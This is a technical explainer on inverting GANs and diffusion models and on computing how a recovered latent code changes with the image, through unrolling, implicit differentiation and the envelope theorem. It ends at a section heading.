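# Gradients through the inversion of generative models, and encoders as differentiable surrogates

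## Generators, latent codes and three ways to invert an image

Inverting a generative model means finding the input from which the model would produce a given image. The model is a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. A model trained on photographs of faces, for instance, produces new faces. Inversion is useful because the list of numbers is easier to edit than the picture. *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example, in which an editor inverts a portrait, shifts the recovered numbers in a direction that corresponds to age or to smiling, and runs the model again to get the same person older or smiling.

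Inversion is also used in tools that protect photographs from manipulation, in classifiers that clean up their input, and in watermark detectors. People who build or attack these systems usually also want to know how the recovered latent code would change if the image changed slightly. The most accurate inversion methods for the earlier models don't provide this directly.

### Generators and latent codes

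The generator, G, is a trained network that turns a latent code, the vector z, into an image, G(z). Early work on inversion dealt with generators from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* as pairs of competing networks. The generator makes images from random vectors, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator can no longer do so. Training doesn't produce a mapping from images back to latent codes, so inversion has to happen afterwards, with the generator fixed.

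The code is far smaller than the image. The generator in Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold*, turns 100 numbers into a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which has 12,288 values. StyleGAN, the family of GANs on which most later work relies, turns 512 numbers into an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, with over three million values. The range of the generator, meaning the set of all images it can produce, is therefore a thin surface within the space of all images. (StyleGAN also adds random noise at each layer for fine texture, which thickens the surface somewhat.)

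StyleGAN has three spaces in which to search for an image's latent code. The vector z is drawn from a simple random distribution, and a small mapping network turns it into a second vector of 512 numbers, w, which controls the image more directly. Normally every layer of the generator receives the same w. In the extended space w+, each of the 18 layers gets its own vector, for a total of 9,216 numbers.

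### The inverse problem

Given an image x, inversion looks for the code whose output resembles x most closely:

z* = argmin over z of L(G(z), x)

The loss L measures how different two images are. Most methods add two terms. The first is pixel error, the squared difference between corresponding pixel values. The second is perceptual error: both images pass through a network that somebody has already trained to recognise objects, and the loss compares the activations, or features, at some of its inner layers. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, write the sum as

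L = (λ/N) ‖G(z) − x‖² + Σⱼ (λⱼ/Nⱼ) ‖Fⱼ(G(z)) − Fⱼ(x)‖²

where Fⱼ is the output of the j-th chosen layer of VGG-16 (a standard image classifier), N and Nⱼ count the values compared, and the weights λ are all 1. They used four layers. With pixel error alone their reconstructions of faces came out too smooth, and reconstructions of cars and paintings by a face generator drifted towards the average face. Zhu and colleagues had earlier settled on a similar mixture of raw pixels and features from AlexNet, an older classifier.

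### Inversion by optimisation

The direct way to solve the problem is to start with some code and improve it step by step using the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each number in the code. The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule backwards through the network, layer by layer, and takes an amount of computation comparable to running the network forwards. It works because the generator and the feature network both consist of differentiable operations.

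The procedure of Abdal and colleagues is typical:

1. Choose a starting code, either at random or the average w of the generator.
2. Generate the image and compute its loss against the target.
3. Backpropagate the loss to the code, leaving the generator's weights alone.
4. Move the code a small step against the gradient, and return to the second step.

They ran 5,000 steps for each image, which took just under seven minutes on a V100 graphics processor. The optimisation settled after only about 1,000 steps for faces but needed nearly all 5,000 for paintings. Xia and colleagues cite experiments in which covariance matrix adaptation, which tries out batches of codes instead of following gradients, did best on difficult image sets such as photographs of cars.

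The gradient in this loop measures how the loss changes with the code while the image stays fixed. The loop does not compute how the final code z* changes with the image.

### Encoders and hybrids

An encoder, E, replaces the loop with a single forward pass. It is trained once, on a large collection of images, to minimise the sum of L(G(E(x)), x) with the generator fixed. Because the encoder is an ordinary network, backpropagation runs through it from code to image, so it can serve as a surrogate for a slower inversion method.

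Encoders are much faster than optimisation but less accurate. *HyperStyle* (Alaluf, Tov and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on photographs of celebrities. Optimisation in w+, with at most 1,500 steps, took 227.55 seconds per image, while pSp, a widely used encoder, took 0.106 seconds, roughly 2,100 times less. Pixel error was 0.034 for the encoder and 0.020 for optimisation. Similarity to the original person, measured by a face-recognition network, was 0.56 for the encoder and 0.78 for optimisation. The encoder produced plausible faces that often didn't quite match the person. *WarpGAN* (2025), which inverts a generator of three-dimensional heads, lists pSp at 0.054 seconds on newer hardware.

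Hybrid inversion starts the optimiser from the encoder's prediction. Zhu and colleagues tested all three approaches on 500 images from each of five collections, and measured the remaining loss:

| Images | Optimisation | Encoder | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | 0.155 | 0.210 | 0.140 |
| Churches | 0.319 | 0.338 | 0.250 |
| Outdoor scenes | 0.176 | 0.198 | 0.145 |
| Handbags | 0.299 | 0.302 | 0.242 |
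| Shirts | 0.284 | 0.265 | 0.184 |

The hybrid did best in every case, beating plain optimisation by about 10 per cent on shoes and 35 per cent on shirts. On shirts, the encoder alone also beat the optimiser, even though the optimiser minimises exactly this loss for each image separately and the encoder had not been trained on those images. The optimiser must have stopped well short of the best code. Zhu and colleagues attribute the encoder's performance to the fact that similar images pass through the same weights and get similar codes, so training on one image also helps with many others. This regularity helps reconstruction, but it may be a drawback when the encoder stands in for the optimiser, because the encoder's codes can vary less between similar images than the optimiser's do.

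Some later hybrids use the encoder throughout optimisation. Xia and colleagues describe one that adds the penalty ‖z − E(G(z))‖ to the loss to keep the optimiser near codes the encoder would produce. Other work tried to make encoders reconstruct images as well as optimisation does. *ReStyle* (2021) runs the encoder several times, each time giving it the previous reconstruction along with the target, but reports that optimisation still typically reconstructs better.

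Two later methods adjust the generator to the image using a hypernetwork, a network that predicts changes to another network's weights. Alaluf and colleagues reached a similarity of 0.76 in 1.2 seconds, and *HyperInverter* (2021) reports quality on a par with optimisation of each image at 3,000 times the speed. Changing the generator hardly matters for editing, but it matters a good deal to anyone interested in the code itself, because in the method of Alaluf and colleagues the code is still the one an ordinary encoder produced, and the gain in accuracy comes from the altered generator.

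### Why inversion is hard

The loss is non-convex. A convex loss is shaped like a single bowl, so every downhill path reaches the bottom. Because G bends the space of codes through many layers, this loss has many hollows, and where the optimiser ends up depends on where it starts. Zhu and colleagues needed more than 100 random starts for a stable reconstruction. Abdal and colleagues found that starting from the average face cut the final loss for faces by about 12 per cent compared with a random start, while for dogs the random start did better by about 8 per cent. Their test set held only 25 images in five categories, so the percentages are rough, but the starting point did change the result.

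They also inverted an image, used the reconstruction as the next target, and repeated this seven times. After the first round, every target was an output of the generator, so a perfect code for it existed, but the optimiser still lost a little detail in each round.

How bad this is depends on the generator. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), which introduced StyleGAN2, reports that inversion often altered the backgrounds of images generated by the original StyleGAN but reconstructed StyleGAN2's images almost perfectly. StyleGAN2 was trained with a penalty that made its output vary more smoothly with the latent code.

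A second difficulty is that several codes can give the same image. Xia and colleagues illustrate this with a one-layer generator, x = ReLU(Wz + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each positive output gives an exact equation for z, but a zero output gives only an inequality, because the value before ReLU could have been zero or any negative number. With enough zeros, a whole region of codes fits the image equally well. Mathematical guarantees of stable inversion exist for deeper networks, but they assume conditions such as random Gaussian weights and layers that widen by a constant factor, which trained generators often don't meet.

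StyleGAN's noise inputs further weaken the link between image and code, because an optimiser can adjust them too. *Image2StyleGAN++* (2019) reports that this raised reconstruction fidelity from about 20 decibels to as much as 45, which means a squared error about 300 times smaller. Much of the image's fine detail is then stored in the noise. The StyleGAN2 paper's method also optimises the noise, but penalises any coherent pattern in it so that the content stays in the code.

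The last difficulty is that a real photograph generally lies outside the range of the generator, so no code reproduces it exactly. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* reports that inversion visibly changed even photographs from StyleGAN2's training set. The fit gets worse the further an image is from the training data. The shoe generator of Zhu and colleagues left a loss of 0.140 on shoes, 0.398 on handbags and 0.451 on shirts.

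The w+ space eases the problem by providing 9,216 numbers to adjust. Using it, Abdal and colleagues got a face generator to reproduce cats, cars and paintings reasonably well. But when they blended the codes of two such images, the outlines of human faces appeared halfway between them, which suggests that the codes altered a face to match each image rather than representing what the image showed. The StyleGAN2 paper objects to w+ because it gives codes to images that should have none, and searches only in w. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, add that the codes recovered for images from outside the training domain are unstable, and that small perturbations of these codes badly distort the picture.

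The latent code found for a photograph therefore depends on the loss, the latent space, the starting point and the number of steps as well as on the photograph. Any statement about how the code responds to a change in the photograph holds for one such combination.

### From GANs to diffusion models

Most of the methods above date from 2016 to 2022, and research on them has largely ended. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Inversion*, find that interest in GAN inversion has fallen year by year, and that optimisation of latent codes in particular is no longer a focus. They say this is because optimisation is too slow for practical use and diffusion models make better images.

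A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many small steps until an image remains. Inverting the model means recovering the starting noise, for example by running a deterministic version of the steps backwards (DDIM inversion). Chen and colleagues sort the methods by how much training they require: some use the model as it is, some fine-tune it, and some add a trainable module. One such module is an encoder, as in GAN inversion, trained to reduce computation. They say diffusion inversion gives better results than GAN encoders, but its repeated steps take a lot of computation and, as with GANs, closer reconstruction makes editing harder. They expect improvement from diffusion transformers and rectified flows, newer designs that need fewer steps.

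GAN inversion is still in use. *WarpGAN* applies it to views of a head from new angles, and *Geometry Preserving Loss Functions Promote Improved Adaptation of Blackbox Generative Model* (2026) inverts images into StyleGAN2's w+ space as a step in adapting the generator to a new kind of picture.

### Who wants the gradient of the recovered code

Three kinds of people can use the derivative of z* with respect to x. The first is someone who posts a photograph of herself and does not want strangers to invert it and edit her face. She wants to alter the photograph imperceptibly so that inversion returns a misleading code. The altered photograph is called a cloaked image.

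Another is an attacker facing a classifier that inverts its input first. The classifier labels the reconstruction G(z*) instead of the image it received, because reconstruction is meant to remove malicious changes. Xia and colleagues list adversarial defence among the applications of inversion. The attacker needs a change that survives the inversion and still produces the wrong label.

The third is the designer of a watermark detector. Some watermarks are patterns in a diffusion model's starting noise, and the detector recovers that noise from the image to look for the pattern. With the gradient, the designer can adjust the system so that the detector recovers the pattern more reliably. An attacker can use the same gradient to try to erase the watermark.

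The calculation is similar in each case. For the cloaked photograph, the task is to find a change δ that moves z*(x + δ) as far as possible from z*(x) without changing any pixel value by more than ε, the perturbation budget. With a budget of 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, a colour value of 100 can end up between 92 and 108, a change most viewers will not notice. The gradient shows which pixel values to raise and which to lower. Without a way to compute it directly, the person making the change could estimate it by nudging one value at a time and inverting the image again after each nudge. But at the 227 seconds per inversion that Alaluf and colleagues measured, a single estimate of the gradient for three million values would take about 23 years.

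In cloaking, the person who alters the image is the defender and the person who inverts it is the attacker. These roles are reversed with the classifier, and with a watermark that somebody tries to erase. The same method may therefore be called a defence in a paper on privacy and an attack in a paper on classifiers.

A threat model specifies what each side knows and may do. White-box access means full knowledge of the opposing system. For an inversion method, this means knowing the generator's weights, the loss, the starting code, the optimiser and the number of steps. Grey-box access means partial knowledge, such as when the generator is public but the inversion method is secret. Black-box access means no knowledge of the internals, and at most the ability to submit images and see the outputs.

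For most neural networks, anyone with white-box access can compute the gradient, because they have the weights and can backpropagate. Inversion by optimisation is an exception, because someone may know every setting of the procedure and still have no ready derivative of its result.

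## Why gradients do not pass easily through the inversion loop

Papers on inversion often call encoders end-to-end models and distinguish them from optimisation. An end-to-end model is one chain of differentiable operations from input to output, so gradients can pass all the way back through it. *JoIN* (2023), which inverts several GANs jointly, makes this distinction. *UnGANable* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) also calls backpropagation through the optimiser "intractable" because the optimiser isn't an end-to-end model.

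An optimiser can fall short of this in several ways:

- The software doesn't record the loop, so it has nothing to backpropagate through.
- The software does record the loop, but the record takes too much memory or time.
- Backpropagation returns a gradient, but the gradient is too large, too small or too erratic to use.
- The derivative doesn't exist, because an arbitrarily small change to the image makes the recovered code jump.

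Better software can solve the problems of recording and memory, but it can't fix a useless or missing derivative, which comes from the shape of the loss and how the optimiser searches it.

### What the software records

An automatic-differentiation library, such as PyTorch or JAX, records the operations that lead to a result, and backpropagation goes through that record in reverse. At each step of an ordinary inversion loop, the library records how the loss follows from the code z, computes the gradient with respect to z, and deletes the record. The program then updates z without recording the update. Over 500 steps, the image x influences z each time G(z) is compared with x. At the end, the library has only the 512 numbers in z and no record of that influence, so it can't compute the derivative of z with respect to x.

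A programmer can switch the recording on and write each update as a differentiable operation. Blondel, Berthet and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation*, point out that this means rewriting the solver inside the library, and that not every solver is suitable. Covariance matrix adaptation is poorly suited because it ranks a batch of random codes and keeps the best ones. A small change to the image usually leaves the ranking unchanged and occasionally reorders it, so the ranking has no useful derivative.

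### Unrolling the loop

Unrolling treats every step of the optimiser as a layer of a very deep network and backpropagates through all of them. The derivative is easiest to follow for a loss of half the squared pixel error, L = ½‖G(z) − x‖². Let J be the Jacobian of the generator, the matrix of first derivatives of G(z) with respect to z. The gradient of the loss in z is Jᵀ(G(z) − x), and a step of size η is

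zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η Jₜᵀ(G(zₜ) − x)

Now let Dₜ be the derivative of zₜ with respect to the image, a matrix with one row for each number in the code and one column for each pixel value. The image affects the new code in two ways. It appears directly in the bracket, which contributes ηJₜᵀ. It has also affected the old code zₜ, and a change in zₜ alters both the starting point of the step and the gradient there. Adding these up gives

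Dₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) Dₜ + η Jₜᵀ

where H is the Hessian of L in z, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Each step therefore multiplies the running derivative by (I − ηH) and adds ηJᵀ. The recursion begins at D₀ = 0 if the starting code doesn't depend on the image. In hybrid inversion it does, and D₀ is then the derivative of the encoder.

For this loss, the Hessian is

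H = JᵀJ + Σᵢ (Gᵢ(z) − xᵢ) ∇²Gᵢ(z)

The first part never curves downwards. The second part depends on how strongly the generator curves and how badly the image still fits, and it can outweigh the first part early in a run.

For a code of 512 numbers and a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, D has about 100 million entries, but few people need them all. Moving the code away from its old value requires only the gradient of the distance between the old and new codes. Because that distance is a single number, one backward pass through the unrolled loop computes its gradient.

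### The price of the record

Blondel and colleagues note that the memory needed to backpropagate through a loop grows in proportion to the number of steps. If one step, including the generator, the feature network and the gradient computation, requires storing 2 gigabytes of intermediate values, then 500 steps require 1,000 gigabytes. A graphics processor with 80 gigabytes would run out of memory after 40 steps.

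Checkpointing avoids this by recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them all. The program stores only the code at the start of each step, which is 512 four-byte numbers, or about 2 kilobytes, so 500 codes take up roughly 1 megabyte. During the backward pass, the program reruns each step from its stored code, backpropagates through it and discards the intermediate values. Peak memory stays close to the 2 gigabytes that a single step needs. If backpropagating through a step takes twice as long as running it, checkpointing adds about a third to the total computation. With an optimiser such as Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients, the program must store those averages too, but each is no larger than the code.

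The main obstacle is then time. At the speed of the StyleGAN inversion described earlier, 500 steps would take about 42 seconds. On the same assumptions, a gradient would take four times as long, a little under three minutes, and a search that needs 500 gradients would take nearly a day for one photograph. That is slow but not intractable, a word that better fits cases where the gradient itself is unusable.

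### When the unrolled gradient explodes

Each step multiplies the derivative by 1 − ηh along a direction in which the loss has curvature h (an eigenvalue of H). If the loss curves upwards and the step is small enough, this factor lies between 0 and 1, so the contributions of early steps fade. If the loss curves downwards, h is negative and the factor exceeds 1. With an eigenvalue of −2 and a step size of 0.05, the factor is 1.1, which compounds to about 13,800 after 100 steps and about 5 × 10²⁰ after 500.

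An optimiser usually leaves a region of negative curvature before that many steps, so these figures are for an unusually bad run. The large derivative is still correct, because the distance between two runs that start close together does grow by a factor of 1.1 a step for as long as the curvature lasts. But the derivative describes only very small changes. For a shift of 0.001 in the code at the beginning of those 100 steps, it predicts a shift of nearly 14 at the end, although the numbers in a typical latent code lie within a few units of zero. The runs enter regions where the loss curves differently long before they are that far apart, so a gradient like this is a poor guide to the effect of a pixel change of 8 out of 255.

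Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, found the same product of matrices when they differentiated an optimiser's result with respect to its own settings. In a small example, they minimised (w − 4)(w − 3)w², which has two local minima, from a fixed start at −1.2. With low momentum the optimiser settled in the minimum at w = 0, and with somewhat higher momentum it escaped to the deeper one near 3.5. With more steps, the final loss became an almost discontinuous function of the momentum, with enormous gradients at the transitions. They also trained a small neural network for 40 steps at learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, and runs that were similar at first produced drastically different networks.

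*Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) links such explosions to the eigenvalues of the matrix that carries each state to the next. In its experiments on a simulated walking robot, gradients exploded under one random set of controller weights but not when those weights were multiplied by 0.01, so the behaviour varies from case to case. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that when a classifier runs an optimisation loop on its input, differentiating through the loop is possible, but the gradients often explode or vanish.

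A common remedy is truncation, which backpropagates through only a few of the steps. This limits the growth, but it also biases the gradient. When Metz and colleagues used truncation to tune a learning rate that was already close to the best value, short truncations moved the rate away from that value because the sum of the truncated gradients was anti-correlated with the true gradient.

### Implicit differentiation

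Implicit differentiation ignores the steps and uses a condition that the finished code satisfies. At a minimum, the gradient of the loss is zero:

Jᵀ(G(z*) − x) = 0

If the image changes by a small amount dx, the minimum moves by some dz*, and the gradient has to be zero at the new minimum as well. The change in the gradient is H dz* − Jᵀ dx. Setting it to zero gives

dz*/dx = H⁻¹ Jᵀ

For a loss with a perceptual term, the negative mixed second derivative −∂²L/∂z∂x replaces Jᵀ. The rest of the derivation stays the same.

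The formula has two main conditions. The optimiser must have converged, because the derivation assumes that the gradient is zero. The minimum must also be non-degenerate, which means that the loss curves upwards in every direction and H has an inverse. The ReLU generator described earlier fails this second condition because a whole region of codes fits the image equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions.

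Even when both conditions hold, the implicit function theorem guarantees a single-valued branch of solutions only near the one already found (*Flexible Differentiable Optimization via Model Transformations*, 2022). Other solutions can exist elsewhere, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the optimiser will reach.

The theorem also requires the gradient of the loss to vary smoothly, but ReLU layers put kinks in the generator. At a kink, there is a set of candidate derivatives instead of a single one. *Automatic differentiation of nonsmooth iterative algorithms* (2022) shows that unrolling and implicit differentiation may then disagree, because the set of limits that unrolling can reach contains every implicit derivative and can contain other values.

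Nobody has to invert H to use the formula. Suppose the quantity of interest is a single number that depends on the code, with gradient v. Its gradient with respect to the image is J H⁻¹ v, which takes three steps to compute:

1. Run the inversion to convergence with any solver.
2. Solve Hu = v for the vector u by conjugate gradients, a method that needs only products of H with vectors.
3. Multiply the result by J.

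An automatic-differentiation library can compute each product of H with a vector using a small multiple of the computation needed for one loss gradient. If the code has 512 numbers, conjugate gradients needs at most 512 of these products in exact arithmetic. Blondel and colleagues recommend conjugate gradients when H is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, as is the case at a minimum, and name other solvers for other cases. If H has no inverse, a common heuristic is to look for the least-squares solution instead.

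The memory needed doesn't depend on whether the inversion took 500 steps or 5,000, and the solver doesn't have to be differentiable. The latent code is also small enough for the full Hessian to fit on an ordinary graphics processor. The Hessian takes about 1 megabyte for a code of 512 numbers and about 340 megabytes for the 9,216 numbers of the w+ space.

### How the two derivatives meet

*Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) describes unrolling as differentiating the path the algorithm takes, and implicit differentiation as differentiating the conditions that hold at the solution. The results agree only once the algorithm has reached the solution.

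A generator with one number in and one number out shows how slowly this can happen. Let G(z) = 0.1z. Then J is 0.1 and H is 0.01, and the implicit formula gives a derivative of 0.1/0.01 = 10. With η = 0.5, each unrolled step multiplies the running derivative by 0.995 and adds 0.05:

| Steps | Unrolled derivative |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 3.94 |
| 500 | 9.18 |
| 1,000 | 9.93 |
| Limit | 10 |

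If H stays constant, the unrolled derivative is η(I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …)Jᵀ. This geometric series, called a Neumann series, adds up to H⁻¹Jᵀ if every eigenvalue of I − ηH lies between −1 and 1. For systems that feed an optimiser's decisions back into a prediction, *From Sequential to Recursive* (2025) uses this series to prove that unrolling infinitely many steps gives the implicit gradient.

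Both 3.94 and 10 are correct, but for different procedures. If a manipulator stops the optimiser after 100 steps, a change of 0.01 in the image moves the code she gets by 0.0394. The value is 10 if she lets the optimiser converge. Anyone who uses the implicit formula therefore has to know, or guess, that the manipulator runs the optimiser to convergence.

The table also shows that truncating backpropagation shrinks the gradient. A run of 1,000 steps has nearly converged, but backpropagating through only its last five steps gives 0.25, and through only the last step gives 0.05. *One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms* (2023) shows that the accuracy of the one-step shortcut depends on how fast the algorithm converges. The shortcut works poorly for gradient descent with small steps, but well for Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by H⁻¹ before each step. In the example,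 backpropagating through only the last Newton step gives the full 10.

In general, the derivative converges later than the code. In *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020) recall Gilbert's 1992 result that if every step multiplies the distance between any two codes by at most κ < 1, the error in the code after t steps is of order κᵗ, but the error in the derivative can be of order tκᵗ. When κ = 0.995, the extra factor t seriously delays the derivative's convergence.

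The error in the derivative can also grow before it shrinks. In *The Curse of Unrolling*, Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022) analysed quadratic losses and found that the step size with the fastest eventual convergence can make this error grow during a long initial phase. The length of this phase is proportional to the condition number, the ratio of the strongest curvature to the weakest. At a condition number of 1,000, the error can grow by a factor on the order of 1,000 and peak near step 1,000, while the loss falls and so does not reveal the problem. Smaller steps avoid the growth but converge more slowly.

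It is unclear how much this matters for images. *PRDP* (2025), on differentiable physics, looked for the effect in iterative linear solvers and found it practically irrelevant. The effect can't occur with G(z) = 0.1z, because the curvature is 0.01 for every image. It is possible in a trained generator, where the curvature changes with the code, but such a generator doesn't satisfy the assumptions of Scieur and colleagues.

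### A comparison on codes fitted to images

*Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (Shor, Fetaya and colleagues, 2025) compares these gradients on a system that resembles GAN inversion. The decoder is a small network that turns pixel coordinates into pixel values. Most of its weights are the same for all images, and a code of 512 numbers adapts it to each image. The system fits this code to an image with ten gradient steps, and a classifier then labels the code. An attacker needs a gradient through those ten steps to change the image so that the classifier mislabels it.

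The results below are for the attack on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, with pixel changes of up to 16 on a scale of 256. Lower accuracy means the attacker had a better gradient.

| Gradient | Classifier accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.1% | – |
| Unrolling all ten steps | 54.0% | 9.8 |
| Five steps, starting from the clean image's code | 44.0% | 2.5 |
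| All ten steps, backpropagated in segments of five | 43.8% | 10.3 |
| Implicit differentiation | 74.5% | 14.0 |

Full unrolling gives the exact derivative of the procedure, yet both truncated versions beat it. Shor and colleagues blame vanishing gradients. Whatever the cause, the exact derivative wasn't the most useful one, even for a loop of only ten steps. When they replaced the loop's derivative with a crude stand-in, the identity, accuracy fell to 16 per cent. (That figure hardly changed between budgets of 4 and 32, which is odd for an attack with a limited budget, so it needs an independent check.)

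Implicit differentiation did worst. Shor and colleagues explain that a loop with few steps doesn't reach the minimum that the formula assumes. They also used a different solver for this attack, with up to 20 iterations, so the gradient was for a code that the classifier would never have received. They call the method the lightest computationally, but in their own timings it was the slowest of these four attacks, and its advantage is that it uses less memory. The formula may work better for an inversion of 500 or 5,000 steps, which may come closer to a minimum.

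They also tested three-dimensional shapes, which took 500 steps each, but didn't attempt full unrolling for these. They judged that it would require too much memory and computation, and they reported severe vanishing or exploding gradients. Checkpointing would have solved the memory problem but not the gradient problem.

### A generator whose codes jump

In the examples so far, the derivative exists, even if it is hard to compute or use. For G(z) = z², it sometimes doesn't. When x is positive, the loss ½(z² − x)² has two minima, z = √x and z = −√x, and both reproduce the image perfectly. Gradient descent with small steps goes to the code with the same sign as its starting point.

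With x = 1, the starting points 0.001 and −0.001 lead to the codes 1 and −1. If the starting point is fixed, the recovered code follows one branch smoothly as x changes. But in hybrid inversion, an encoder predicts the starting point from the image. If a small change to the image moves that prediction across zero, the final code jumps by 2 and has no derivative at that point. The implicit formula returns 0.5 on one branch and −0.5 on the other, so its output does not reveal the jump.

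The derivative along the positive branch can be calculated from J = 2√x and H = 4x:

dz*/dx = 1/(2√x)

The derivative is 0.5 at x = 1, 5 at x = 0.01 and 50 at x = 0.0001. At x = 0 the two minima merge, H is zero and the derivative is infinite. For negative x, which lies outside the generator's range, the best code is always 0, so the derivative is 0.

Starting at exactly z = 0 causes a different failure. For positive x, the gradient there is zero because J is zero, so the optimiser never moves. Unrolling gives a derivative of 0, which is correct for this run, but any other start would have led to one of the two solutions. At x = 1 the curvature at z = 0 is −2, as in the earlier example of growth, so when η is 0.05, the distance of a code slightly off zero from that point grows by a factor of 1.1 per step.

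Some real methods also start with a code of all zeros, including *Style Generator Inversion for Image Enhancement and Animation* (2019), which then runs 1,000 iterations. A trained generator is unlikely to be symmetric about zero the way z² is, so the optimiser will normally move away from that starting point. But the loss can still have ridges, and a small change in the image can change which side of a ridge the optimiser goes down.

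### Restarts, clipping and early stopping

Practical inversion programs add further discontinuities. Many run the optimiser from several random codes and keep the result with the lowest loss. Even with fixed starts, a small change to the image can change which result is best, so the output jumps to a code that may be far away, although the loss barely changes. With fresh random starts, the same image can give different codes on different runs, so the recovered code isn't a function of the image, and at most an average over the starts is differentiable.

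Some methods clip each number in the code to fixed limits. This has a milder effect, because the code doesn't jump as the image changes; only its derivative does. When a number reaches its limit, it stops responding to the image, and its derivative is zero until the optimiser moves it back inside.

Early stopping makes the number of steps depend on the image. With G(z) = 0.1z again, a start at zero and η = 0.5, an optimiser that stops once the remaining error is at most 0.1 takes 460 steps for x = 1. Once x passes about 1.003, it takes one more step, and the code jumps by 0.005. Between jumps, the code changes at a rate of 9.0 per unit of x, which is the gradient that backpropagation through the 460 steps gives. Over a longer range of x, the jumps raise the average rate to 10. Unrolling misses their contribution because it holds the number of steps fixed.

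### The reconstruction error is easy to differentiate

Some people need to know only how the reconstruction error responds to the image. Write the minimum loss as

ℓ(x) = min over z of ½‖G(z) − x‖²

By the chain rule, x affects ℓ directly and through z*. The effect through z* is the gradient of the loss in z multiplied by dz*/dx, and at the minimum that gradient is zero. Only the direct effect remains:

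dℓ/dx = x − G(z*)

This is the envelope theorem. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains informally that the theorem lets us treat the minimiser as a constant. The gradient is then the difference between the image and its reconstruction, and computing it requires no Hessian or record of the loop. *Machine-Learning-Compatible CALPHAD-type Optimization from Phase Equilibria by Auto-differentiation* (2026) uses the theorem in materials science to avoid the memory and computation needed to differentiate through an inner minimisation.

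The theorem gives a sensible answer even where the code has no derivative. For G(z) = z², the minimum loss is 0 when x is positive and ½x² when x is negative. This minimum is differentiable at x = 0, where the derivative of the code is infinite. It doesn't matter which of the two codes the optimiser finds, because both give the same reconstruction. The minimum loss has a kink only where two equally good codes give different reconstructions.

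Ablin and colleagues worked out how large the error in each gradient estimate is when the optimiser stops early. If the code is off by a small amount e, the error of the simple formula is proportional to e. The error of implicit differentiation is proportional to e², and backpropagation through a converging loop comes close to that. This advantage disappears when the gradient is of something other than the loss that the optimiser minimised, such as the distance between two codes. The errors of implicit differentiation and backpropagation through the loop are then proportional to e, and the simple formula doesn't estimate the gradient at all.

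Pushing the image in the direction of the error, x − G(z*), does not change the code to first order, so the error is a poor substitute target for someone who wants to mislead an inversion. The code would shift by H⁻¹Jᵀ(x − G(z*)), and Jᵀ(x − G(z*)) is zero at a minimum. Geometrically, the image moves directly away from the generator's range, so the best-matching point on the range stays the same.

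### Estimating the gradient by brute force

The brute-force estimate described earlier, known as finite differences, slightly changes one pixel value at a time. For a 256 by 256 colour image, one gradient takes 196,608 inversions, plus one for the unchanged image. At 42 seconds per inversion, one gradient would take about three months, and a search that needs 500 gradients would take about 130 years. The implicit formula takes much less computation because it works with the 512 numbers of the code instead of the pixels.

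Finite differences are more practical as a check on another method. Changing all the pixels at once along a proposed direction takes only two inversions and shows whether the code moves as far as the computed gradient predicts. If the code jumps by 2 between the two images, the estimated slope is 2,000 for a change of 0.001 and 20,000 for a change of 0.0001. An estimate that keeps growing as the change shrinks is a sign that the derivative doesn't exist at that image.

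## How far the recovered code moves when the image changes

The implicit formula gets simpler when the optimiser has converged and the generator reproduces the image exactly. The residual G(z*) − x is then zero, so the second part of the Hessian vanishes and H equals JᵀJ. The derivative of the code with respect to the image becomes

dz*/dx = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ = J⁺

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. The Jacobian J turns a small change in the code into the resulting change in the image. J⁺ works in the other direction: given a small change in the image, it returns the change in the code that comes closest to producing it. If the generator can produce the change, the match is exact. If the change is perpendicular to the generator's range, J⁺ returns zero and the code stays where it is.

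### Singular values

The singular values of J measure how much the image changes when the code moves in different directions. A code of 512 numbers has 512 perpendicular directions, each paired with a direction in image space. Moving the code by a length of 1 along one of them moves the image by a length σ, the singular value, along the paired image direction. A step along a direction with a large σ might turn the head, while an equal step along one with a tiny σ might slightly change the shading of a wall.

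If the image moves a distance d along an image direction with singular value σ, the recovered code moves d/σ, so inversion has a sensitivity of 1/σ in that direction. Sensitivity is largest, at 1/σ_min, along the direction in which a given change in the code moves the image least.

A generator with two numbers in its code might have singular values of 2 and 0.1. An image change of length 0.05 along the strong direction then moves the recovered code by 0.05/2 = 0.025. A change of the same length along the weak direction moves it by 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, 20 times as far. A change of that length halfway between the two directions moves it by about 0.35, nearly all of it along the weak direction.

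The reconstruction moves by 0.05 in all three cases, because the new code reproduces the new image. A shift of 0.5 in the code therefore looks large only when we compare the codes rather than the reconstructions.

### How uneven real generators are

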